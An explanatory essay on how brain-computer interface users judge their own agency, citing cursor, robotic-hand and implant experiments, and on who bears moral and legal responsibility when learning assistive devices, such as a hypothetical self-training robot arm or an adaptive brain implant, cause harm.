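When the speech interface prints what Casey Harrell meant to say, he can confirm that the sentence is right, but the screen doesn't show how much of it came from his brain signals and how much from the language model. It may feel to him as though he said it. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, the feeling or judgement that one caused an action or its effect.

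People sometimes claim outcomes they did not produce. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes how a sociologist in the 1960s watched St Louis taxi drivers throw dice hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Most buttons at New York's pedestrian crossings do nothing, because timers run the lights, but few people notice. People can also fail to recognise outcomes they did cause. Participants in the 2016 cursor experiment did not know they influenced the cursor's route, so they had no reason to claim it.

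### Feeling, judgement and the comparator model

The feeling of agency is a faint background sense of control that accompanies ordinary movements. The judgement of agency is a considered conclusion about who did something, and it can draw on anything the person knows. For example, a woman alone in a room might flip a switch and hear a loud bang. The bang doesn't feel like something she did, but she concludes that she caused it because nobody else was there.

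The comparator model, which Chris Frith and colleagues developed, explains the feeling as a by-product of the way the brain controls movement:

1. She intends to pick up a cup, and her motor system turns the intention into a command to the muscles.
2. The brain uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will look and feel like.
3. The arm moves, and her senses register the result.
4. The brain compares the result with the prediction. If they match, the movement feels like hers. If they don't, the feeling weakens or disappears.

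*Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* (Dutta, 2025) describes two comparisons in this model. A match between predicted and actual sensations produces the feeling of agency, and a match between the goal and the actual result produces the judgement of agency. If that is right, a user whose assistant reaches her goal by an unexpected route could judge that she did it without feeling that she did.

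The psychologist Daniel Wegner gave the motor system a much smaller role. On his theory, people infer that they caused an action if they thought of it beforehand, the action fits the thought, and they see no other plausible cause. Moore and others later combined the two theories. They proposed that the brain weighs several cues and relies most on the most reliable ones. A standard formula for such weighting is

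A = w·a + (1 − w)·b, where w = (1/σₐ²) / (1/σₐ² + 1/σ_b²)

Here a is the evidence from the brain's prediction, b is the evidence from what the person sees, and the σs measure how noisy each is. If they are equally noisy, each counts for half. If the prediction is four times as noisy as the visual evidence, it counts for only 6 per cent. A beginner with a BCI has little idea what an imagined movement will do to a cursor, so she would have to rely almost entirely on the screen.

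### Questions and clocks

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people whether they feel in control. But they may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear, and answering makes them reflect on a feeling they would otherwise barely notice. Researchers therefore also use indirect measures, most often intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they are.

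Patrick Haggard and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2002. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and used a clock face to report when each event happened. Compared with when each occurred alone, the key press seemed about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval between them seemed about 61 milliseconds shorter. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart.

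Psychologists disagree about what this shows. Moore describes evidence that binding depends partly on the brain's predictions and partly on what happens afterwards. When a tone was very likely to follow a key press, the press seemed to happen later even on trials without a tone. When a tone was unlikely, the shift occurred only if the tone sounded. Changing people's beliefs about what caused the tone also changes binding.

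Some researchers doubt that binding has much to do with agency. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that it also occurs when a machine presses the key, and argued that it reflects a perceived link between cause and effect. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found similar binding when people sat still and watched a virtual hand press a button. If these critics are right, a BCI user could show binding for a movement that her assistant made, only because she saw the movement cause its effect.

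### A cursor that sometimes obeyed

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), 15 people moved a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. Only people who could control the cursor reasonably well took part in the main experiments. On some trials, the researchers delayed the cursor's response to the EEG, reversed the cursor's direction, or moved it at random. After each trial, participants answered yes or no to whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

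| What the cursor did | Trials on which people felt in control |
|---|---|
| Followed the decoder at once | 84% |
| Followed it 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Moved opposite to the decoder's output | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% |

The decoder recognised the imagined hand about equally well in all conditions, so the quality of the brain signals does not explain the differences. Whether participants claimed control depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the direction they were supposed to send it. They were more likely to claim control than to deny it once that share passed 62 to 68 per cent, depending on the condition. The decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07 per cent of the remaining variation.

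This led to false claims of control when the manipulation corrected a participant's poor performance. Suppose the decoder pointed the wrong way 70 per cent of the time. On a reversed trial, the cursor would then go the right way 70 per cent of the time, and the participant would probably say that she was controlling it, even though her success came from the reversal.

The effect of the delay is usually taken as support for the comparator model, because lag also weakens the sense of agency for bodily movements. But delays of up to a second made no difference here, whereas a few tenths of a second can matter for bodily movements. With the longest delay, the cursor followed brain activity from before the participant started to control it for its first seconds, so it probably went the wrong way more often. The threshold was 62 per cent both with the longest delay and with none, which suggests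 that people noticed where the cursor went rather than how late it was.

When the cursor moved in reverse, participants mostly denied controlling it, although their brain signals determined every movement. They were wrong if they meant that they had no influence, but right that they lacked control, because they could not use their influence to reach the target. They did not know which trials were reversed, and they had been told to keep imagining the hand that the arrow had indicated.

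### A robotic hand and a tone

In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (2021), Caspar, De Beir and colleagues measured the sense of agency with both questions and time estimates. In their first study, 27 people pressed a key with a finger and later made a robotic hand press it by imagining a hand movement. Each press produced a tone after a short delay, which participants estimated in milliseconds. On average, their estimates did not differ between their own hand and the robotic one, and the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Caspar and colleagues concluded that people can have a sense of agency without sensations from a moving body.

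The average conceals two differences that cancel out:

| Delay | Estimate with own hand | Estimate with robotic hand |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 210 ms | 290 ms |
| Longest | 624 ms | 541 ms |

With the robotic hand, people's estimates rose only about 60 per cent as much from the shortest delay to the longest as they did with their own hand. We would expect this if they were worse at judging time and tended to guess somewhere in the middle. They always used the robotic hand second, and they reported being much more tired by the end. The equal averages are therefore weak evidence of an equal sense of agency. Caspar and colleagues also point out that without a passive condition, in which something else moves the finger, they can't tell how much binding either hand produced.

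The answers to direct questions are more informative. Nobody told participants how accurately the decoder classified their brain activity, but those with more accurate decoders felt more in control of the robotic hand. Accuracy accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in felt control in the first study, and about 9 per cent in a second study with 30 new people. Caspar and colleagues take this as evidence that the sense of agency in BCI use is not just an illusion. It is also what we would expect from the cursor experiment, because a better decoder more often makes the hand do what the person wants.

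In the second study, people gave slightly shorter time estimates on trials when they felt more in control. The correlation was reliable but tiny (−0.106), so each measure explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the other. If both measure the sense of agency, they must capture quite different parts of it.

Nierula (2019), in *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements*, included a passive condition in which people just watched their virtual arm move. Controlling the arm through a BCI gave people a sense of agency, which was stronger when they imagined the movement than when they used brain responses from visual areas, although the intention and the resulting movement were the same. The sense of agency therefore seems to depend on what the user does mentally as well as on what she sees.

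### A man who could feel his hand move

The participants in these experiments were beginners who could not feel what the machine was doing. *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022) studied a man with tetraplegia who had used an implant in his motor cortex for two years. The system decoded which of four hand movements he intended, then stimulated his forearm muscles to move his hand. He had little feeling below the injury but could still sense the position of his wrist.

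In some trials the researchers produced the opposite of the movement he had attempted, for example closing the hand when he had tried to open it. They could do this separately to his muscles and to a virtual hand that he saw on a screen over his own. Each time, they asked whether he had felt in control.

| Virtual hand | Own hand | Felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | As intended | 100% |
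| Opposite | As intended | 68.9% |
| As intended | Opposite | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

For this man, sensations from the arm mattered somewhat more than vision. This need not contradict the findings of Evans and colleagues, because their participants had no such sensations. Both results fit the theory that people use the most reliable cue they have.

In an earlier experiment, in which only the virtual hand gave informative feedback, the participant said he was in control in 93.8 per cent of the trials where the hand moved as he intended and 5.2 per cent of those where it did the opposite. He could tell very well whether the movement matched his intention. But the experiment doesn't show whether he would have noticed if the right movement had occurred without his brain signal, because it included no such trials.

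The implant's recordings also differed depending on whether he felt in control. But after Serino and colleagues removed the effects of the feedback and the type of movement, the slower electrical signals explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in his answers and confidence. A later analysis that included his data, *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, links the sense of agency to brain activity before the movement begins. Even a perfect reading of such signals would show only whether he felt in control.

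### How users talk about success and failure

*What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) reports what nine people with physical impairments said about their experience of active BCIs and of BCIs that respond to where the user directs attention. Two had implants, and eight had managed to operate a BCI. All eight felt that they were the agent, mainly because the output usually matched what they had in mind. One user, called Walter in the study, said "it was me who was active" even though the system did something other than what he commanded about 5 per cent of the time.

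They disagreed about what caused failures. Walter got cross with himself for not concentrating. Wolfgang first blamed his concentration too, then wondered whether the measurement was poor or the computer had too little time. Nicole, who had an implant, said the equipment was usually at fault when training went badly, because "my brain was doing what it was supposed to do".

Kögel and colleagues suggest that users who take credit for successes but deny responsibility for failures may have an illusion of control. The interviews can't confirm this, because nobody compared the users' accounts with records of what their decoders had done. Nicole may have been right about the equipment. Walter may have blamed himself for the decoder's mistakes, in which case he too claimed an outcome that the system produced. Kögel and colleagues also offer another explanation, which is that ordinary language has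 no established way to describe an action that a person and a machine produce together.

### Whether a helpful assistant makes false claims more likely

An assistant that completes a user's movements makes the outcome match her intention more often. If people judge their control mainly by that match, they should say they have more control as the assistant improves, even if they contribute the same amount or less.

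Experiments with false feedback support this prediction. According to *Mine Works Better*, Alimardani and colleagues had people control a robotic avatar that responded correctly 80 per cent of the time. When they raised the rate to 90 per cent by adding successes that the users' brain signals had not produced, ratings of agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. In van Acken's *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications* (2012), participants believed they were moving a virtual hand by imagining gestures, but the hand followed a fixed program, so any agency they reported was an illusion.

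However, the participants given false feedback had no reason to suspect another cause, and van Acken had led them to believe there was none. A user who knows that her wheelchair steers itself round obstacles has another possible explanation for every smooth turn, which on Wegner's theory should weaken her sense that she caused it. In a 2012 mouse-pointing experiment by David Coyle and colleagues, people kept their sense of agency, as measured by binding, when the computer helped a little, but lost some of it when the computer helped more. Assistance would therefore be most misleading when the user cannot see it and it never surprises her.

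None of the participants in these experiments used an AI copilot that guesses the user's goal. Researchers could test how such a copilot affects the feeling of control by replacing the user's signal with her own shuffled recordings on some trials, as in the tests of actual control described earlier, and asking after every trial whether she felt in control. They would then compare trials that ended equally well. If she felt in control of successes as often with shuffled signals as with real ones, her feeling would not depend on what she had contributed.

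A false sense of control can affect performance. *Mine Works Better* also describes an experiment in which flattering feedback helped people who were bad at producing the right brain signals but made those who were good at it worse. An assistant that hides errors could make a skilled user careless in the same way, and she would see no errors that could alert her to the problem.

### "Did I do that?"

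Before today's copilots existed, Haselager raised the question in *Did I do that?* (2012) about devices such as a wheelchair that senses its surroundings and finds its own path. Haselager thinks the most confusing cases are those in which control passes from the user to the device without any sign. The user may then be unsure whether she caused the outcome, good or bad.

Suppose a woman in a wheelchair approaches a doorway on the left, and the wheelchair's own plan is to go straight on. If she commands "left" and it turns left, she made the turn. If it goes straight on, it has overridden her command. But if its plan was also to turn left, either her command or the plan alone would have been enough. Even an engineer with a complete record of the trip could not attribute the turn to just one of them, so her uncertainty in this case isn't a failure of self-knowledge.

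Over many trips, the experimenters could still measure how much her commands matter by looking at the doorways where her command differs from the wheelchair's prediction. As the predictions improve, there are fewer such doorways, so she has fewer chances to find this out for herself.

### The system as a second self

The user of a passive BCI gives no commands, so she can ask whether the machine has understood her, but not whether it obeyed. The psychologist Stephen Fairclough has analysed neuroadaptive technology in these terms, using the example of a learning program that estimates a student's mental workload and offers help when she seems overloaded.

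If the program helps just when she feels overloaded, she comes to treat it as an extension of herself, which Fairclough calls a quasi-self. If it offers help when she feels fine, or does nothing while she struggles, she experiences it as a quasi-other, something separate that seems to have its own opinion of her, and she has to decide whether to trust the program or herself. The philosopher Don Ihde had earlier used "quasi-other" for machines that people treat almost as another person.

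Fairclough thinks the quasi-self is the greater danger. A student who disagrees with the program at least examines how she feels, but one who is used to agreeing may stop checking and adopt its estimate. He also expects the interface design to matter, because a gauge that is always visible encourages constant comparison and a program that imposes help gives her no say in whether she needs it.

His main evidence is a 2015 experiment in which people's ratings of their own state moved closer to the system's assessment as they used it. But people might have learned to notice signs of strain that they used to miss, much as a runner with a heart-rate monitor learns what 150 beats a minute feels like. Distinguishing this learning from distortion would require giving people false readings on some days and comparing their ratings with a third measure, such as how many errors they make.

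Deferring to the system can also be sensible. Suppose a workload decoder is right 78 per cent of the time, about the accuracy in the air traffic control study, and a student is right 70 per cent. If high and low workload are equally common and their errors are independent, the decoder is right in 60 per cent of the cases where they disagree. If the student is right 85 per cent of the time, the decoder is right in only 38 per cent of those cases. A student usually has no way to find out whether her own accuracy is closer to 70 or 85 per cent.

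A 2010 experiment by Lynn and colleagues more directly supports the worry about self-knowledge. Participants tried to move a line on a screen with what they thought was a BCI, but a computer program controlled the line. They reported more intentions to move the line when it moved frequently than when it moved rarely. They seem to have inferred their own intentions partly from the machine's behaviour. The experiment used a sham device in a laboratory, and it does not show that people lose track of important or lasting intentions. But a neuroadaptive system that acts on brief, barely noticed reactions uses the kind of mental state people are most easily misled about.

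It is therefore plausible that feedback distorts people's knowledge of their own momentary states, but this is unproven for anything deeper. Even accurate feedback can mislead. The woman who is trying to quit smoking, for instance, might take a decoder's report of her craving to mean that she does not really want to quit.

### What a user's word can establish

The figures from Evans and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much a report of control is worth. Suppose a cursor follows the user's brain signals on half of the trials and moves at random on the other half. She says that she controlled it in 84 per cent of the first kind and 39 per cent of the second. When she says yes, the probability that the cursor was following her rises from 50 per cent to

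84/(84 + 39) = 68 per cent

When she says no, it falls to 16/(16 + 61), or 21 per cent. Her answers are useful evidence, though far from proof. Such answers are less useful from some people than from others, because claims to have controlled the random cursor varied widely between participants.

Suppose a user's brain signals steer a cursor on the first half of the trials, and on the second half an assistant ignores her signals but takes the cursor where she wants it just as often. If her answers about whether she feels in control depend only on where the cursor goes, she says yes equally often in both halves, so a yes leaves the probability that her signals were steering at 50 per cent. Asking more users, or asking her more often, would not help. To find out what difference she makes, a test would have to change her signal or her goal.

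That test still depends on the user's own report, because someone has to say what the goal was. At least for a deliberate command, she is usually the best judge of what she was trying to do and whether she got the result she wanted. She can also report that the machine surprised her, which a record of successful movements would not show. A man trying to say "sitter" will know if the language model changes it to "sister", but if the model correctly guesses "sitter" from his last ten sentences, he may be just as sure that he said it himself.

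## Who is responsible for what the system does

If Casey Harrell's sentence says what he meant, it hardly matters whether he or the language model supplied the word "sitter". But when a machine injures someone, the injured person will want to know who caused the injury, who was at fault and who will pay, and these may be three different people.

Suppose a woman who can't use her hands has a robot arm mounted on her wheelchair. She selects an object by looking at it, and the arm uses her ErrPs to learn how to fetch it. A company developed the arm and defined its reward. A home-care service, the deployer, leases the arm to her and has left its learning switched on in her home. An occupational therapist, the clinician in this case, recommended the arm, calibrated the decoder and visits once a month.

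The task reward includes a small bonus for speed and a larger penalty for moving fast within half a metre of a person. The brain signal adds α(0.5 − p) to this reward, with α = 0.3. The woman hates waiting, so the decoder usually reports an error when the arm slows down for a visitor.

| Movement near a person | Task reward | Decoder output p | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0.6 | −0.03 |
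| Fast | −0.02 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

The task reward alone would keep the arm slow, but the woman's reactions train it to move fast, as they would at any α above about 0.07. After a few weeks the arm rushes past everyone, and one evening it breaks the wrist of a neighbour reaching for the kettle. The woman is looking at her cup and does not see his hand.

### Cause, blame and liability

On the usual test, a person is causally responsible for the injury if it would not have happened but for something she did or failed to do. The woman meets this test, because the arm would have stayed slow without her reactions. So do the developer, who could have set α at 0.05, the deployer, who could have switched the learning off, the neighbour, who could have stayed at home, and perhaps the therapist, who might have noticed the habit on her last visit. Because so many people meet the test, it settles very little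 about who is responsible for what the system does.

Moral responsibility here means deserving blame. Philosophers usually require that the person had control over what happened, and that she either knew what she was doing or was at fault for not knowing.

Legislators and courts decide who is legally responsible, and they can hold someone responsible who did nothing wrong. In many countries an employer must pay for damage that a careless employee causes at work, however carefully the employer chose and trained that employee.

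### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. One of his examples resembles the accident in the kitchen. An advanced version of Sony's robot pet AIBO discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops round a flat and injures a small child. The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
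2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results of using it as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
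4. For some of the harm it does, therefore, nobody meets the condition in step 1, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so morality and law need a new way to deal with these cases.

The argument depends most on step 3. Matthias supports it by pointing out that a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, and that reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which involves making mistakes. A person often can't supervise the machine either, because it is too fast or has better information. As the machine adapts to its surroundings, its programmer transfers part of her control to them. In the kitchen, the woman's own brain responses were the part of the surroundings that most shaped the arm's behaviour. But this doesn't give her the control that the developer lost, because she couldn't predict what the arm would do either.

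The usual reply is that designers and deployers are responsible for the risks they chose to create. The developer could have predicted that an arm rewarded for whatever its user finds acceptable would learn to hurry past people she isn't watching, even though it could not have predicted that the arm would hit this neighbour on this evening. Matthias seems wrong to say, in a footnote, that a statistical fact about a machine's errors is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". We blame a drunk driver who hits someone, even though he could have known only the statistical risk beforehand.

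Matthias also grants that a manufacturer of learning lifts might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning, though he adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell. This is a fair point about a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts, where a fixed program would work badly. It does not help the arm's developer, who could let learning determine the arm's path and still limit its speed near people with a few lines of ordinary code that training would not change.

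If everyone takes reasonable care and the machine still causes a kind of harm that nobody could have imagined, nobody deserves blame. Matthias himself describes such a case, in which a NASA technician loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the delay of radio signals. We call that an accident and share the cost. When a learning machine causes an accident, the victim needs compensation, but it is not clear that the lack of a culprit is a gap in responsibility.

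Responsibility is harder to assign when several people each contribute a little. The developer may have expected the deployer to set a speed limit, the deployer may have trusted the factory settings, and the therapist may have trusted both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility becomes harder as systems become more complex. But the difficulty is largely in finding out who did what, and good records can reduce it.

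### What each party controlled and could foresee

The developer had the most control. It chose the reward formula, the value of α and the size of the penalty, and it let learning determine the arm's speed near people. It could also have predicted the problem, because the threshold of 0.07 follows from two task rewards and two decoder outputs. The developer set the rewards itself, and it could have measured the decoder outputs by asking an impatient person to test the arm with somebody standing nearby.

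The deployer decided that the arm should keep learning in people's homes, and only the deployer could compare one home with another. If a fast movement near a person hits someone once in 10,000 times, and the woman's arm makes ten such movements a day, she can expect a collision about every 2.7 years. A service with 100 arms that have all learned the same habit can expect one every ten days. She could hardly notice the risk from her own arm, but the deployer would notice it if it collected accident reports, and it is at fault for not knowing if it doesn't collect them.

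How much the therapist could foresee depends on what the company told her. If she knew that the arm kept learning, and saw it shoot past the woman's daughter last month, she should have reported the incident. If the training course presented calibration as a one-off procedure, she had little reason to watch for changes in how the arm moved.

The woman decided to use the arm and invite visitors, but she did not choose her reactions, the formula or the speed. She had noticed that the arm was getting faster and was pleased, but that doesn't mean she knew it was dangerous. She would be more to blame if it had grazed another visitor the week before and she had kept quiet because she liked the speed.

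On these facts, the developer bears most of the blame, and the deployer bears a good deal if it was not monitoring the arms. Blame doesn't have to add up to 100 per cent, because two people who each ought to have prevented an injury can both be fully to blame for it.

### If she can't suppress the signal or stop the arm

Some people might be able to restrain their irritation when they know a machine is learning from it. If the woman could do this and knew what was at stake, her impatience would be an ordinary fault, like that of a passenger who keeps urging a driver to go faster. If she can't restrain her irritation, nobody can fairly blame her for it.

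They might still blame her for an earlier choice. In 1956, New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of Emil Decina, a driver who had a seizure at the wheel and killed four children. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but he had decided to drive alone knowing that he was prone to seizures. By the same reasoning, the woman could be at fault for using the arm around visitors if she knew that her impatience was making it dangerous. But Decina could have taken a bus, whereas she may have no other way to drink, and a choice with such poor alternatives deserves less blame.

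The argument that the woman agreed to all this is also weaker when people can't withhold the signals. The UK's data protection regulator asked a jury of 20 members of the public to consider neurotechnology, and its report appeared in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar*, the jurors strongly agreed that brain data differs from other personal data because it captures things that people can't fully control. When the woman agreed to let the arm use her reactions, she could not have known what it would learn from them.

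A means of stopping the arm may restore her responsibility only if she has a chance to use it. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, discuss an implant that predicts epileptic seizures. If it shows the patient a warning light that turns red as the risk rises, she can get off her bicycle, and she may be accountable if she ignores the warning. If it acts without telling her, she bears some responsibility for having agreed to the implant, but none for what follows from a particular seizure. Similarly, people with an implanted defibrillator had no say in whether it delivered a shock, and up to 13 per cent of them received shocks they did not need.

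Kellmeyer and colleagues conclude that a person who is more closely involved in the system's decisions has more autonomy and also more responsibility. This is sound where involvement gives her usable information and enough time. The arm moves at one metre per second when it is fast, so it crosses the last half-metre in half a second, which is about as long as she needs to react. To stop it before it covers a distance d, its speed must be below

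v = d / (t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ is her reaction time and t₂ the time the system needs to detect her command. If she has to give the command through a decoder that needs two seconds of EEG, the limit for half a metre is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2 metres per second. With a switch under her chin that registers in a tenth of a second, it is about 0.8. (Both figures leave out the distance the arm travels while braking.) At the speed it had learned, neither would have saved the neighbour's wrist, even if she had been looking at him.

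A stop button that nobody could have used in time doesn't help her, and it makes her look negligent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. If the arm had no stop button, nobody would accuse her of failing to press it, and the developer would have to explain why it left one out.

### Devices that also stimulate the brain

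The arm learned from the woman's brain and acted on the world. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) use "closed-loop neurotechnology" to mean a device that reads brain activity and stimulates the brain in response, without a doctor deciding on each pulse. They ask whether such a device can infringe its user's mental rights, such as the right to mental integrity or to freedom of thought. They consider only devices whose whole loop lies within the skull, which excludes robot arms and wheelchairs, and they set aside questions of responsibility.

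Their example is a patient, X, who has an implant for depression. She knows that it will adapt to her brain activity, and she has agreed to stimulation that works on the serotonin system, as her earlier medication did. After several months, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates the dopamine reward circuit instead. The depression stays away, but X becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. Tesink and colleagues argue that agreeing to a device that adapts does not mean agreeing to everything it might do. They compare the case to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and also carries out another procedure because she has noticed some suspicious spots.

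Whether the device has infringed X's rights depends, in their view, on how it is related to her as an agent:

| Relation | What it means | X's euphoria |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Device and user act separately, as two people would | Infringes her rights if her consent did not cover it |
| One agent | The device is part of her own agency, much as the visual cortex is | Infringes no right, any more than an unwelcome memory does |
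| Hybrid agency | They are separate agents that sometimes act as one | Depends on whether they were acting as one at the time |

The one-agent view is most tempting when a device helps produce many of a person's thoughts and actions. The philosopher Walter Glannon argues that sharing control of one's behaviour with an implant is not fundamentally different from sharing it with the brain's unconscious processes. But rights of this kind normally hold only against other people, so a device that is part of X cannot infringe X's rights. Tesink and colleagues note the objection that an action caused by the device's states rather than her own may not be her action at all. To answer it, one would have to count the device's states as part of her mind.

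Hybrid agency fits the view, favoured in the literature on relational agency, that user and device are partners. But it is hard to say what the partnership consists of. When two people carry a table upstairs, each is partly aware of what the other intends. The device may track X's brain closely, but she has no idea what it is about to do, so Tesink and colleagues doubt that the two can have a joint intention. They also admit that it may be hard to tell when the two are acting together.

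The one-agent view oddly implies that the more completely a device takes over producing someone's mental states, the stronger the case for calling it part of her, and the weaker her claim against it. She would have no claim against a device that interfered with all of them. Tesink and colleagues recognize that the view could leave people with too little protection and suggest that other safeguards may be needed instead. One could also take this implication as a reason to reject the view, or at least to require that she endorse what the device does before it counts as part of her.

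If the one-agent view also applied to the robot arm, whatever the arm did would be something the woman did. She would have no complaint against the arm, and the neighbour would have one against her, since he or she is a separate person whether the woman and the arm count as one agent or two. Tesink and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which is about responsibility and a device outside the skull. But it is a reason to be careful about describing machines as extensions of their users.

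### Can a device infringe a right?

One of the analysis's two premises is that only a moral agent can infringe a right. Lightning can trigger a seizure, and a cat can contaminate a water tank and make someone who drinks from it delirious, but neither infringes anyone's rights. This premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow that X's rights are safe if her device is not a moral agent. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a village infringes rights even though the tiger doesn't.

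Tesink and colleagues find it less plausible that the designer or the doctor infringed X's rights, because neither controlled nor foresaw the particular stimulation. Matthias reasoned the same way about harm, and the same reply applies here. The designer did not choose that pulse, but could have made the device unable to stimulate the reward circuit. Tesink and colleagues object to requiring a doctor's approval before the device does something unusual, because a patient about to have a seizure can't wait for an answer. A fixed list of permitted sites and intensities would avoid that delay.

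The other premise is that a device can be a moral agent. Tesink and colleagues base this on a definition Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004. Under this definition, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting and can adapt the rules that govern those changes. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can have morally good or bad effects, even if it has no mental states. Floridi and Sanders treat blameworthiness as a separate matter. Critics such as Kenneth Einar Himma hold that a moral agent must be conscious, because it has to be able to reason about right and wrong.

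The cat example is hard to reconcile with this combination of premises. The cat interacts, acts on its own and learns, and its visit to the water tank had bad effects, so it seems to be a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders' definition. Yet Tesink and colleagues use it as an example of something that can't infringe rights. Either the cat did infringe somebody's rights or, as seems more likely, infringing a right takes more than the definition requires. On one account they quote, a person infringes the right to mental integrity by *intentionally* interfering with someone's mind. An agent without mental states could do this only if behaving as though it had an intention were enough.

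Kellmeyer and colleagues deny that a thermostat is autonomous, but think that a device has some autonomy once it uses machine learning to make decisions that its engineer can't fully predict. Such a device also seems to meet their criteria for moral agency. This makes its status depend on what the engineer knows. If better tools allowed her to predict its behaviour, it would stop being an agent without having changed. They also mention the reply that the engineer has a "meta-autonomy" because she decides how much freedom to build in, and so remains accountable however freely the device behaves.

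Treating a device as an agent may be useful in practice because it directs attention to what the device does from moment to moment, which the intentions of people who were not there may not explain. But an investigator can study that behaviour just as well without calling it moral agency. Calling it that also creates a responsibility gap through the choice of terms if the device wrongs someone but can't be blamed, and the people behind it did not do the wronging. Tesink and colleagues leave room for blaming a doctor who knowingly lets the device continue, either as an accomplice or for negligence, but the doctor could be blamed for negligence without treating the device as a wrongdoer.

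### What the law assigns

European law addresses this by regulating the companies that make and use such systems. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Its preamble names machine-brain interfaces as a technology that could make such manipulation easier. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect, though the preamble exempts lawful medical treatment, for instance when the patient has given explicit consent. Patient X's case would therefore depend on what she had agreed to.

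The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. It bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it generally requires deployers to tell people when such a system is in use. It is uncertain whether these rules cover an ErrP decoder, because the preamble counts surprise and satisfaction as emotions but not pain or fatigue, and perceiving an error is not clearly any of these.

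If the robot arm is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the Act as adopted treats its AI as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems take effect later than the Act's bans. The developer has to manage risks, make the system keep logs and design it so that people can oversee and interrupt it. The deployer has to monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. The woman has no such duties, because someone who uses a system privately does not count as a deployer. These rules do not determine who pays for the injury to the neighbour's wrist.

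That is the subject of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), on liability for defective products. The directive counts software as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The neighbour would have to show that the arm was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his injury. He would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

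Under EU law, a product's ability to learn is a factor in judging whether it is defective. The EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* lists this factor in the Commission's original proposal, and the adopted directive extends it to new features that a product acquires. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The EU has therefore largely rejected the argument that nobody is liable for harm nobody could predict, at least where the product is defective and the directive covers that kind of harm.

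The deployer could be liable like a manufacturer if it substantially modified the arm, for example by removing a speed limit. The woman's part in the training would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the neighbour, since the directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party also contributed to the harm. National law governs whether the manufacturer could then recover some of the money from her, as well as any claim that the therapist was negligent.

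International standards are broader and weaker. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers products from design to disposal, but it is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* points out. According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, it calls for clearer oversight of products that can influence behaviour or make people dependent on them. In *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology*, Curtis, the head of UNESCO's New Delhi office, lists accountability and meaningful human oversight among its principles. These principles are sensible, but they don't settle who is responsible when a developer and a deployer each say that oversight was the other's job.

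In October 2026 the Centre for Future Generations published RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), on BCIs that might raise people's abilities above the normal range. No commercial BCI has yet been shown to do this reliably in everyday conditions. RAND found that the difficulties of governing such devices depend mainly on how and where people use them and on who bears the risk and has control, and much less on whether a device counts as augmentation, so the findings are also relevant to an assistive arm. No single body of law is sufficient, and RAND names accountability over a product's whole life as one of the issues that fit no current framework. Its recommendations include protecting the right to refuse, making a device's effects reversible and requiring accountability throughout the device's life.

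### What remains unassigned

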